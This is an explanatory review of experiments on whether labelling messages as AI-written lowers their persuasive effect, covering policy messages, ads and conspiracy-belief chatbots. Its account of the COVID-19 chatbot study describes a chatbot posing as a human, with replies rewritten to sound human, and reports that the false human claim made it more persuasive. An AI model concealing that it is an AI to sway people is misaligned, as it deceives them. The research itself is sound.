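# Does disclosing AI authorship reduce the persuasiveness of AI-written messages?

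## The question and the ways to test it

Disclosing AI authorship means telling an audience that an AI wrote the message, or that they are talking to an AI. Disclosure matters most for persuasive writing such as political appeals, health campaigns and advertising, which large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT) can produce in bulk at very little cost. Many people expect an argument to be less persuasive once readers know that a machine wrote it, and researchers have tested this in experiments. The answer matters in practice because of disclosure laws such as the European Union's AI Act.

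### The experiments that raised the question

Disclosure can only reduce the persuasiveness of AI messages if those messages can change minds. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) showed that they can in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, which reports three survey experiments on 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. The team preregistered all three, meaning they publicly filed their questions and planned analyses before collecting the data.

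Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message, and then rated their support again. In the first experiment, the policy was a total smoking ban in public places. One group read messages by GPT-3, an OpenAI model. Another read messages that ordinary people had written from the same instructions, with a $100 bonus for the most persuasive. A third read AI messages that other participants had picked from sets of five as the most likely to persuade. The control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing. The second experiment repeated this design with the newer GPT-3.5 and a far more divisive policy, a ban on assault weapons. The third experiment dropped the human-written group and compared readers of GPT-3.5 messages with a control group on four policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave.

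Compared with the control group, the AI messages raised readers' support by 3.62 points for the smoking ban, 1.81 points for the weapons ban and 3.15 points across the four policies. Messages by lay writers raised it by 3.36 and 2.35 points in the two experiments that included them. These effects are small, but Bai and colleagues note that they are typical of research on political persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and likewise found almost no average gap between AI and human persuaders (0.02 of a standard deviation), although results varied a good deal between studies. Both findings concern older models, and in experiments from 2026 AI was more persuasive than even expert humans.

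Bai and colleagues did not tell participants who wrote the messages. In the second experiment, they asked participants to guess the author, and 94.4% of those who had read an AI message chose some kind of human. The experiments therefore measured how persuasive AI text is when readers think a human wrote it. According to Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, Robb Willer, one of the researchers, studied the message, while his Stanford colleague Zakary Tormala studied the messenger. It remained unclear whether the same words would have persuaded people under an AI label, a statement that an AI wrote them.

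### Two things that "persuasive" can mean

Researchers who study AI labels measure persuasion in two main ways. Some measure perceived persuasiveness by asking readers how convincing a message is. Others measure attitude change by asking readers for their own opinion before and after the message and taking the difference.

How convincing readers rate a message can differ from how much it changes their opinions. Suppose a reader's support for paying college athletes is 40 out of 100. She reads a short message in favour, finds it stiff and one-sided, and rates its convincingness at 30 out of 100. But the message included a figure for college sports revenue that she had never seen, and when asked for her opinion again, she answers 45. That five-point shift is larger than the average shift AI messages produced in any of the experiments by Bai and colleagues. Conversely, a reader who already supports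 the policy at 95 may call the message excellent and not change her opinion at all.

The two measures are moderately correlated. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results and found a correlation of .41 between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes. But this is weak evidence that a label that lowers ratings also makes a message less persuasive. Suppose an AI label made every reader rate a message ten points lower but changed nobody's opinion. Readers who gave higher ratings would still tend to hold more favourable attitudes, so the correlation would not change.

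In a small experiment with a different kind of disclosure, ratings of persuasiveness and changes in opinion gave different results. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot that received their heart rate and pupil size in some conversations. Halfway through, the researchers told participants about the sensing. Persuasiveness ratings were lower in the later conversations, but participants' opinions moved towards the chatbot's side about as much as before. The sample was small, and because the disclosure always came in the middle of the session, tiredness or boredom could explain the lower ratings. The study is therefore more useful as an example of how the two measures can differ than as evidence about disclosure.

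Attitude change is a more relevant outcome than perceived persuasiveness for anyone worried about AI propaganda. Participants may report a shift because they sense that the researcher wants one, but this matters less than it might seem when comparing labels, because every group is under the same pressure. Perceived persuasiveness is still useful as evidence of what people think of AI writing. Problems arise when an analysis combines the two measures. Hölbling and colleagues preferred measures closer to belief or behaviour, but for one study of vaccination messages they had only ratings of effectiveness.

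### Two comparisons

To measure the effect of an AI label, an experimenter can compare it with either a human label or no label. A human label says that a person, often described as an expert, wrote the same message. With no label, readers are told nothing about the author.

The first comparison isolates the effect of the source, because both groups are told about an author and the only difference is whether that author is a machine. The second comes closer to what a disclosure rule would change. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* that most proposed rules would label AI text but not human text, so the realistic alternative to an AI label is no label.

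The two questions can have opposite answers in the same experiment. The invented figures below show the average attitude change, in points, that the same message produces in each condition.

| Invented experiment | AI label | Human label | Unlabelled | AI label minus human label | AI label minus unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 12 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 11 | 0 | −3 |

In experiment A, naming a human expert as the author makes a message three points more persuasive, while labeling it as AI-written has no effect. Headlines that people are less persuaded by AI than by a human expert and that disclosing AI authorship makes no difference would both be accurate. In experiment B, naming any author, human or AI, makes readers equally wary, so a disclosure rule would still make AI messages three points less persuasive.

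The unlabelled condition is also not fully neutral, because readers guess who wrote the message. When Gallegos and colleagues asked readers of unlabelled messages, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. An AI label can only change the beliefs of readers who did not already suspect AI, so the difference between labelled and unlabelled messages should shrink as more people assume that text is AI-written. A working disclosure law might widen the difference, because readers who are used to seeing labels could take a missing one as a sign of human authorship, an effect that a survey experiment with a single message cannot capture.

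### Telling "no effect" from "not enough data"

A label can't affect readers who overlook it, so experimenters include a manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants noticed and believed what they were told. Gallegos and colleagues put theirs at the end, after participants had given their opinions. In the version printed in the 2025 preprint of the study, participants rate the authorship on a scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated", then say whether they had wondered about it before the survey brought it up. Placing the check late is sensible. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) argue in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* that a check can alter the answers that follow it. A question about AI authorship just before the opinion question would draw participants' attention to authorship again, and more strongly than the label did.

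It is safer for the main analysis to keep all participants in their randomly assigned groups, including those who fail the check. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, warn that dropping those who fail can introduce substantial bias, because some inattentive people pass by luck and some attentive people misread the question. In studies of AI labels, the readers who refuse to believe that an AI wrote a message may also be the ones who found it unusually good. If so, removing them from the AI group leaves readers who were less impressed on average, which makes the label appear to reduce persuasiveness more than it does.

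The next difficulty is that the effects are small. Researchers usually express the uncertainty in an estimate as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. In the smoking-ban experiment, Bai and colleagues estimated that the AI messages were more persuasive than the human ones by 0.26 points, with an interval from −1.60 to 2.12. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant, but the true difference may not be zero. The data are consistent with anything from a human advantage of about a point and a half to an AI advantage of about two points.

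Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call reading "not significant" as "no effect" one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature. They recommend an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, the researcher names the smallest difference that would matter in practice, say 3 points. The researcher then tests whether the data rule out a difference above +3 and, separately, whether they rule out one below −3. If the data rule out both, any real difference is probably too small to matter. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3 gives the same result.

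The result then depends on the limit chosen. For the smoking-ban messages, the 90% interval runs from roughly −1.3 to 1.8, so with a limit of 3 points the AI and human messages would count as equivalent. But the AI messages moved readers only 3.62 points in total, so a message could be over four-fifths less persuasive and still count as equivalent. With a stricter limit of 1 point, the test fails, and the data cannot show whether the messages are equivalent. Bai and colleagues set no such limit. They reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses account for the data, and these favoured "no difference" by about 25 to 1 and 23 to 1 in the two experiments with human writers. That is good evidence against a large gap, but there could still be a gap of one point. The same caution applies to any study that reports no effect of an AI label, because losing one point would halve the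 effect of a message that moves readers two points but remove only a tenth of the effect of one that moves them ten.

### Why a label might lower persuasion, raise it or do nothing

One reason to expect disclosure to reduce persuasion is that people discount information from sources they consider incompetent or biased, and there is evidence that this applies to AI. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a message implying that ChatGPT was biased against the reader's party cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. But a bare AI label contains no such warning, so it lowers trust only in readers who already think poorly of AI.

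A second possible cause of a penalty is persuasion knowledge, a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, and of how. According to Wei and colleagues' summary of the theory, people reinterpret a message once they recognise the tactic behind it, and a warning in advance can prompt them to argue back. An AI label would trigger this response only if readers took it as a hint that somebody wants to influence them, and they may well conclude the opposite.

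Tormala, working with Louise Lu and Adam Duhachek, expected the opposite. They gave people arguments against their own views and attributed the same text either to a person or to an AI. Participants were more open to the opposing side when they believed the text came from an AI, which they saw as better informed, less biased and less intent on winning them over. Tormala told Stanford that we tend to dismiss human opponents as uninformed and out to win. If so, an AI label could make a message more persuasive, at least to readers who start out opposed. However, the outcomes Stanford describes are openness, willingness to share and lower hostility towards the other side, and people can show all three without changing their minds.

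Not everyone sees machines as impartial. In the experiment reported in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, participants talked to a chatbot labelled as either AI or human. Those who saw the AI label found the chatbot less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom. Within that group, people who regarded machines as objective tended to change their beliefs more, but there were apparently too few of them to make the AI label seem neutral overall. The prediction that disclosure boosts persuasion therefore depends on an attitude that varies from person to person and may change as people get used to AI.

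The remaining possibility is that readers mostly judge the arguments. Psychologists distinguish a central route to persuasion, in which people weigh what a message says, from a peripheral one, in which they rely on cues such as the author's standing. Hölbling and colleagues explain that the route a person takes depends on their motivation and ability. A paid participant who is given a short text full of statistics and nothing else to read is likely to take the central route, so an author label should have little effect. Gallegos and colleagues add that fact-based writing tends to persuade regardless of who wrote it, and they expect labels to reduce persuasion more if AI systems turn to personal, human-sounding appeals. That seems right, because learning that an AI wrote a message doesn't make a statistic on smoking deaths less true, but it does show that a story about losing one's father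 to lung cancer is made up.

An average effect of zero could also occur because readers react in opposite directions. If the AI label makes half of the participants trust a message less and the other half trust it more, the two reactions can cancel out. Researchers can check for this by comparing groups, such as older and younger readers, but each group is smaller than the full sample, so its confidence interval is wider.

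## Experiments that ask people to judge labelled arguments

Much of the evidence that AI labels reduce persuasion comes from experiments in which people judged how good an argument was. Participants usually thought less of an argument when they believed an AI had written it, although the size of the drop varied widely. None of these experiments measured whether people changed their own opinions.

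### Choosing between human and AI arguments

The political scientists Palmer and Spirling reported an early experiment of this kind in *Large Language Models Can Argue in Convincing Ways About Politics* (2023). They collected arguments for and against positions in US politics from crowd workers and from an LLM, and curated both sets. For four of the prompts, they generated 300 arguments to estimate how many of the model's arguments would be usable.

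They then asked other people, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, Mechanical Turk, to compare the strength of the human and AI arguments. Randomly chosen judges were told who had really written each argument. They preferred the human arguments, while the judges who weren't told found the AI arguments at least as convincing as the human ones. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), describes the drop in preference for the AI arguments as slight.

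Palmer and Spirling call their findings "possibility" results, which is fair because they curated the arguments. The experiment shows what a model can do when a person picks from its output, which is probably how a political campaign would use one. It is weaker evidence of what the model writes on average.

Contests of this kind can also make a small bias look large. If a judge finds two arguments equally strong, even a slight preference for human authors will decide the choice. A contest also can't show whether the label hurt the AI argument or helped the human one, since a gain for one is a loss for the other. In addition, more people failed to complete the task properly in the informed group than in the uninformed group, and Palmer and Spirling excluded them from the analysis. If authorship mattered less to those people than to the rest, the result overstates the preference for human authors.

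Experiments on legal advice and advertising found a similar pattern. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on an LLM's legal advice than on a lawyer's (average ratings of 7.08 and 6.82). According to Noels and colleagues, this advantage disappeared when participants knew the source. They also describe an experiment by Zhang and Gosline in which people rated ads by ChatGPT above ads by human experts. The gap narrowed when people were told who wrote the ads, mainly because they then rated the human ads higher.

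Palmer and Spirling suggest that voters may see language models as potentially dangerous, and they warn politicians about a "liar's dividend". The term originally meant that once the public knows convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake. Similarly, if voters think less of arguments by AI, a politician could discredit an opponent's speech by falsely claiming that a chatbot wrote it. This would work even if AI labels never changed anyone's view of a policy, because the aim is to make the opponent look bad. But the experiment doesn't show that fear of AI caused the preference. Judges may have thought that people deserved more credit for writing their own arguments.

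### One argument under four labels

In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024) showed people the same text under different labels, which avoided the problems of a contest. GPT-4 wrote all the arguments, each about 100 words long, on imaginary subjects in health, finance and politics, so that participants would have no existing opinions about them. The health argument, for example, promoted a made-up stomach drug called Celunova. Each argument had two versions, one based on statistics and the other on a personal story.

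The final sample of 199 people in the UK read a dialogue in which one character, Robert, wonders whether to take the drug Celunova, and his friend Diane shows him a post recommending it. The label attributed the post to an AI, an AI trained on medical data, an average UK citizen or a medical doctor. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how likely Robert was to take it. The other two topics followed the same format, with a financial or political analyst as the human expert. The average ratings were as follows.

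| Label | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55.8 | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| Expert AI | 57.3 | 55.0 | 61.7 |
| Average UK citizen | 71.2 | 62.7 | 66.5 |
| Human expert | 76.8 | 69.3 | 73.2 |

The human expert label scored significantly higher than both AI labels in all three subjects. The average citizen label scored significantly higher than both AI labels in health, but higher than only the plain AI label in finance. In politics, the citizen label scored 66.5 and the AI label 54.6, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055, where the usual cut-off is .05). A 12-point gap is hardly evidence of no effect, and the experiment, with about 50 people per label, was too small to measure it precisely.

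Describing the AI as an expert did not significantly raise its scores in any subject. In politics, the expert AI scored seven points higher than the plain one, so a real benefit is possible. The human experts did not score significantly higher than the average citizen either, even though pilot participants had rated the expert sources as more reliable. Teigen and colleagues suspect that the dialogue format weakened the labels, because the recommendation also came from Diane.

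Another problem with the health result is that part of the 15-point gap between the AI and average-citizen labels may come from the texts rather than the labels. Under the plain AI label, the statistical version averaged 73.7 and the personal story 47.9. For the overall average to be 55.8, roughly 70% of that group must have read the story. With an even split, the average would have been about 61.

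These figures also give only weak support to the idea that an AI label harms personal stories more than statistics. The label's effect differed significantly between the two versions only in politics, where the expert AI scored 74.3 with statistics and 46.9 with a story. With about 25 people per combination of label and version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in health and finance.

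The biggest limitation is that participants predicted what Robert would do, not what they themselves would do or believe. Someone who has no objection to AI advice may still give the AI post a low rating because they expect other people to distrust it.

### Did the AI label lower ratings, or did the human label raise them?

Teigen and colleagues had no unlabelled condition, so the low scores for AI could reflect a bonus for human authors instead of a penalty for AI. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which had people rate the logic of online comments, provides some evidence for such a bonus. The source label made no significant difference to ratings of sound comments, but comments that contained a fallacy were rated almost a point higher with a human label than with no label.

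Karinshak and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to write messages in favour of vaccination and compared them with messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (Lim and Schmälzle, 2023) reports that people in that study rated GPT-3's messages as more effective than the CDC's when none had labels. It also reports that messages with an AI label scored lower, both for effectiveness and for strength of argument, than messages with a CDC label or no label, so the AI label itself apparently lowered the ratings.

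Lim and Schmälzle found a much smaller effect in their own experiment on vaping. They showed 142 Americans aged 18 to 24 a set of 30 anti-vaping messages, 15 generated by Bloom, an open-source model, and 15 taken from tweets by people. About half of the participants saw true labels and the rest saw none. Participants rated each message from 1 to 5 on statements such as "This message discourages me from wanting to vape."

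With labels, the average rating of the AI messages fell from 4.31 to 4.23, while that of the human tweets rose from 4.18 to 4.21. Neither change was significant on its own, but the gap between them shrank significantly, with the AI messages still slightly ahead. When participants ranked the 30 messages from best to worst, the labels made no significant difference. The human tweets were not strong competition, since they were chosen at random from those retweeted at least once. This affects the comparison between AI and human writing, but not the 0.08-point drop in ratings of the AI messages.

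It is unclear whether people who dislike AI react more strongly to the label. In a second study, Lim and Schmälzle found that the label's effect on ratings depended on people's attitudes towards AI. Teigen and colleagues report that, contrary to expectation, participants in that study with more negative attitudes tended to rate labelled AI messages as more effective than human ones, perhaps because they read them more carefully. Teigen and colleagues tested for a similar pattern in their own data and found none.

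A label can also have opposite effects on different texts. In a 2024 experiment in China, 433 people read eight posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated false claims about health and food. A red notice warning of AI-generated content appeared at random above some posts. It lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but raised that of the false ones.

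This result is strange because a general distrust of AI should have lowered both ratings, and more careful reading should have lowered only the second. The researchers measured credibility rather than persuasiveness, and each person saw posts with and without the notice, which probably made the notice stand out more than it would on a real feed. Still, the result shows that a penalty measured on good arguments may not apply to misinformation, which many disclosure rules aim to counter.

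### How much people dislike AI in general

People's reactions to AI-written arguments may be part of a broader reluctance to rely on AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results on how consumers respond to AI, from experiments with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded somewhat worse to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations. On a scale like the one Teigen and colleagues used, that would be about five points, less than half the gap they found between the AI and the average citizen in politics.

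The results vary so widely that a new experiment of the same general kind could plausibly find anything from a strong aversion to AI (−1.20) to a strong preference for it (+0.78). The analysis also covers robots, digital assistants and algorithms in areas as different as investing and transport, so it can't predict the effect of an AI label on a political argument.

It is more useful for identifying which experiments tend to find an aversion. The average was −0.27 when researchers compared AI with a human expert, but almost exactly zero when they compared it with a non-expert. It was −0.38 when the same people judged both the AI and the human, and −0.19 when separate groups did. Results published since 2020 averaged −0.12, against −0.42 for those from 2015 to 2019. Other differences between the experiments could explain these gaps. Still, they suggest that the format Palmer and Spirling chose,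 in which judges weigh human and AI work against each other, tends to make people look more averse to AI. Teigen and colleagues' result is harder to fit into this pattern, because even an average citizen scored well above the AI in their experiment.

### What ratings can show

Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Böhm and colleagues in which participants who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the author as less competent. Learning this did not change how they rated the quality of the advice or how willing they were to use or share it. Asking only about competence would have made disclosure seem more damaging than it was.

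The wording of the question therefore matters. Lim and Schmälzle distinguish questions about whether a message is credible and clear from questions about whether it affects the reader, for instance by making vaping less appealing. In earlier research on health campaigns, answers about a message's effect were closely associated with people's attitudes and intentions, while answers about its credibility and clarity sometimes were not. By this standard, the small drop in the vaping experiment is better evidence about persuasion than the large gaps in the UK experiment, where participants made predictions about a fictional character.

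Hölbling and colleagues warn that ratings of effectiveness may overstate how persuasive a message is, because people give socially acceptable answers or respond to a hypothetical situation. This biases estimates of a label's effect only if the label changes those answers, which it easily could. A person who disapproves of AI in politics can give the AI's argument a low score to express that disapproval, whether or not the argument influenced them.

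For political messages in particular, ratings are a poor guide to how a label affects opinions. In Palmer and Spirling's experiment, people judged AI arguments less favourably when they knew who had written them. Yet Gallegos and colleagues, who measured people's views on policies, found that an AI label did not make messages less persuasive. The two teams used different texts and participants, so comparing their results does not directly test whether ratings predict attitude change.

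Ratings may be a better guide to whether people choose to read a message. Participants in these experiments had to read whatever the researchers gave them, but someone scrolling through a news feed can skip a post when they see an AI label. If people who think poorly of AI writing do that, disclosure could reduce the influence of AI messages even though the label makes no difference to those who read them.

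## Experiments that measure whether people change their minds

Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling a policy message as written by AI or by a human made no significant difference to how far it moved readers' opinions. In their experiment, run on 1 and 2 July 2024, participants gave their opinion on a policy, read a message about it with an AI label, a human label or no label, and then gave their opinion again. The team released a preprint in 2025 and published the results in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026.

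### Policy messages with and without an AI label

The team drew four claims at random from a set of 56 about emerging issues. The claims were that colleges should pay their athletes, that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts, that importing drugs endangers safety controls and the American drug industry, and that geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate) is too risky to consider. The team chose little-debated issues because people without firm views are easier to persuade.

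GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote one message of about 100 words for each claim. The researchers prompted it to include two expert sources and a quotation, and they corrected factual errors by hand. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid research, and 1,601 Americans passed the attention check. According to the preprint by Gallegos and colleagues, the AI-label group read that they would receive information from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy". They picked one of ten numbered models, and its number appeared above the message. The human-label group picked a numbered policy expert in the same way, and the unlabelled group picked a numbered message. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same text whatever they picked, but the procedure made the label hard to miss.

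Average support rose by 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label. The overall average rise was 9.74 points. The table shows the differences between the three groups after adjusting for the policy and for people's starting opinions.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label minus human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label minus unlabelled | 0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
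| AI label minus human label, without people who failed the manipulation check | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 |
| AI label minus unlabelled, with the same exclusions | −0.09 | −1.96 to 1.78 |

Based on the intervals, an AI label could reduce the average effect of 9.74 points by up to 1.73 points (18%) compared with no label, and by up to 2.89 points (30%) compared with a human expert label. Gallegos and colleagues planned their sample to detect a 3-point difference and did not report an equivalence test, but one can be calculated from their standard errors. The 90% interval for the AI label against no label runs from about −1.4 to 1.7 points, so the two would count as equivalent if the limit were 2 points. Against the human expert label, it runs from about −2.6 to 0.5 points, so the two would count as equivalent with a limit of 3 points but not 2. The experiment is therefore better evidence about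 the effect of a disclosure rule than about whether a human expert label has an advantage over an AI label.

According to the published article, 92.0% of participants in the two labelled groups believed the label. The preprint's figure of 94.6% is the rate for the AI label alone; the rate for the human label was 89.3%. These figures appear to rest on a lenient check, since participants also passed if they said they hadn't wondered about the author before being asked. When the researchers dropped the 86 people who failed, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points and came close to significance (p = .063).

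That larger gap is hard to interpret. Of the 86 people dropped, 57 came from the human-label group. If people who didn't believe the human label were also harder to persuade, dropping them raised that group's average artificially. But messages may also be more persuasive when people believe a human expert wrote them, and including people who didn't believe the label may have hidden that effect. Neither explanation suggests that the AI label itself makes messages less persuasive, because the gap between the AI label and no label stayed close to zero.

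The result for older people has a similar weakness. In the older half of the sample, the AI label was 3.13 points less persuasive than the human label (interval −5.80 to −0.46), but only 1.36 points less persuasive than no label, which was not a significant difference. A direct test of whether the AI label's disadvantage against the human label grew with age was also not significant (p = .073). The team examined five characteristics, so one significant result could easily be due to chance. Differences by political party may be worth testing in a larger study. Republicans moved 4.7 points more with the AI label than with no label, while Democrats moved 1.2 points less, but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests.

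Participants also rated the message's accuracy almost the same under all three labels, between 63 and 65 out of 100. Measuring ratings instead of opinions therefore can't fully explain why Palmer and Spirling and Teigen and colleagues got different results. A survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people provides clearer evidence that a label can lower ratings without affecting opinions. An AI label on a news article about a proposed policy lowered the article's perceived accuracy and people's interest in the policy, but not their support for it.

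### How far the result reaches

Calling the source an "expert AI model" praises it, while a legal notice would probably just say that the text is AI-generated. People may also see AI differently now than they did in 2024. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) address both concerns in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They found a plain AI label practically equivalent to no label in conversations with a recent model.

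The choice of issues is a more serious limit. On abortion or gun control, a reader who dislikes the argument might use an AI label as a reason to dismiss it. But messages on divisive issues tend to persuade people less, as the weapons-ban experiment by Bai and colleagues suggests, so a label would have less of an effect to reduce. The messages in this experiment also relied on statistics and expert quotations, so it provides little evidence about personal appeals.

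The participants were not typical either. About 54% used chatbots at least once a month, and 58% had a bachelor's degree. Gallegos and colleagues found no significant effect of the label among participants with little experience of AI, but those participants also earned money by answering surveys online.

### Two conversations about conspiracy theories

A label has more time to affect people in a chatbot conversation, because they may think about who they are talking to each time they reply. Two experiments with similar procedures reached different results. In both, participants described a belief they held, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, argued about it with a chatbot that was trying to change their mind, and rated their confidence again.

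In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether such conversations work because the messenger is an AI. They told participants they were talking either to an AI or to an "expert". Paul Ballot and colleagues at Radboud University and the University of Erfurt asked a similar question about COVID-19 in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (*Scientific Reports*, August 2026). They recruited people in the US and UK with negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine.

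| | Boissin and colleagues | Ballot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 955 | 554, including 187 in a control group |
| Beliefs | Conspiracy theories and other claims that experts reject | COVID-19 conspiracy theories |
| Model | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Human label | "Expert" | Communication student, journalist or trainee social worker |
| Rounds of conversation | 2 | 3 |
| Fall in confidence | About 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between labels | 12.9 points with the human label, 7.1 with the AI label |

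The "expert" label was ambiguous. When participants in that group commented on the conversation afterwards, 45% clearly described a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. There was still no significant difference after excluding those who suspected an AI. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 to 1 in favour of no effect, but the model they compared with no effect included the chatbot's tone and several interactions as well as the label, so the figure doesn't measure the evidence about the label alone. In *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Boissin cautions that the result "does not mean that source effects never matter".

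In the COVID-19 experiment, the difference between the labels was 5.9 points, with an interval from 2.6 to 9.2. Different wording can't easily explain this, because in both groups a second copy of the model rewrote the replies to sound human, with a conversational tone and small errors. The rewriting may have put off people who expected an AI, since they received curt, misspelled messages. Ballot and colleagues think this unlikely, because Boissin and colleagues varied the label and the tone separately and found no interaction between them.

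A bigger concern is that Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that they were talking to a human, leaving 182, but didn't apply a similar test to the AI-label group. The people removed may have been more sceptical in general. If they hadn't changed their minds at all, including them would have lowered the human-label average from 12.9 to about 8.8 points, and the gap between the labels from 5.9 to 1.7. If they had moved as much as the AI-label group did, the gap would have been about 4 points. For the gap to disappear, they would have had to become about 5 points more confident in their conspiracy theory. The exclusions may therefore have inflated the gap considerably, but they probably didn't create all of it.

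Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differ from those of Boissin and colleagues: health matters more to people personally, and public attitudes to AI may have become more negative. The human labels also differed, and a trainee with a detailed backstory may seem less like an opponent than an unnamed expert does. Participants rated the AI as less neutral, which statistically accounted for almost two-thirds of the gap. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, when those who had changed their minds may have been more inclined to call the other side fair.

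Other evidence on human and AI sources is also mixed. Boissin and colleagues cite a working paper by Goel and colleagues in which AI-written corrections of false claims were more persuasive with a human-expert label. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had participants debate an opponent and guess whether it was a human or an AI. Those who believed it was an AI moved more towards the opponent's position. This is only a correlation, and some participants may have lost the argument first and then decided that their opponent was an AI.

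Neither conspiracy experiment had an unlabelled condition, so the COVID-19 result could mean that the human label increased persuasion rather than that the AI label reduced it. Comparing the two labels is still right for chatbots that pose as people, because an honest AI label would replace a false claim to be human. The COVID-19 experiment suggests that this false claim can make a chatbot more persuasive.

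### Openness to opposing views

Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to work better, partly because Lu, Tormala and Duhachek had found that people were more open to opposing views when they came from an AI. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) reports that in one of the four experiments by Lu's team, people were also more willing to look for further information about the opposing arguments. Tormala warns that this openness could also help misinformation spread.

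Gallegos and colleagues also measured attitude change, which is distinct from openness, and found that messages labeled as AI-written had no significant advantage over unlabeled ones. Not all of their participants initially opposed the message, so the label might still help among those who do. The COVID-19 experiment gives less reason to expect this, because everyone in it initially disagreed with the chatbot and the AI label did worse than the human one.

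### Why the arguments may matter more than the author

The best evidence that people respond mainly to the information in a message comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, people in the UK discussed political issues by text with either an AI or a human. The humans included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

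The researchers counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims explained 75%, and participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. When the researchers controlled for the number of claims, AI had no significant advantage over humans.

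The team also made some AI systems write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. These systems made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants rated the slower systems 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale but were less persuaded by them, so any benefit of seeming human did not make up for the missing information.

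This is indirect evidence about labels, because participants weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The researchers also did not vary the number of claims on its own, since the restricted systems wrote shorter and slower messages too. If the explanation is right, a label should matter more when a message contains few facts. The COVID-19 experiment loosely fits this prediction, because its chatbot was instructed to keep messages as short as possible and to hold back information. But Boissin and colleagues used a similar prompt for their human-like chatbot, and the label made no significant difference. An experiment that varied both the label and the number of claims would test this prediction directly.

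When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions only in the original session, as did Ballot and colleagues, so their results do not show whether a label affects how long persuasion lasts.

### Clicks on labelled content

Surveys and arranged conversations miss people who would have ignored the message, but advertising provides some evidence on them. *Is that your best effort?* by Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice (*Journal of Business Research*, June 2026) covers eight studies, some with data from Meta and some experimental. According to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, it found that AI disclosures lowered click-through rates, the share of people shown an ad who click on it, by 2.23 percentage points. People took the disclosure as a sign of low effort and assumed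 the product was poor too. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the ad emphasised the efficiency of machines.

The significance of a 2.23 percentage point fall depends on the starting click rate. Disclosure would remove about three-quarters of the clicks if 3% of viewers would otherwise have clicked, but about a ninth if 20% would have.

The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* gives the loss from disclosure in relative terms and describes tests of visual ads made by humans, by AI or by both. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, ads made entirely by AI raised click-through rates by up to 19% compared with those by human experts. If the 31% loss and the 19% gain applied to the same ads, a labelled AI ad would get about 18% fewer clicks than a human one, so disclosure would more than cancel the advantage of using AI.

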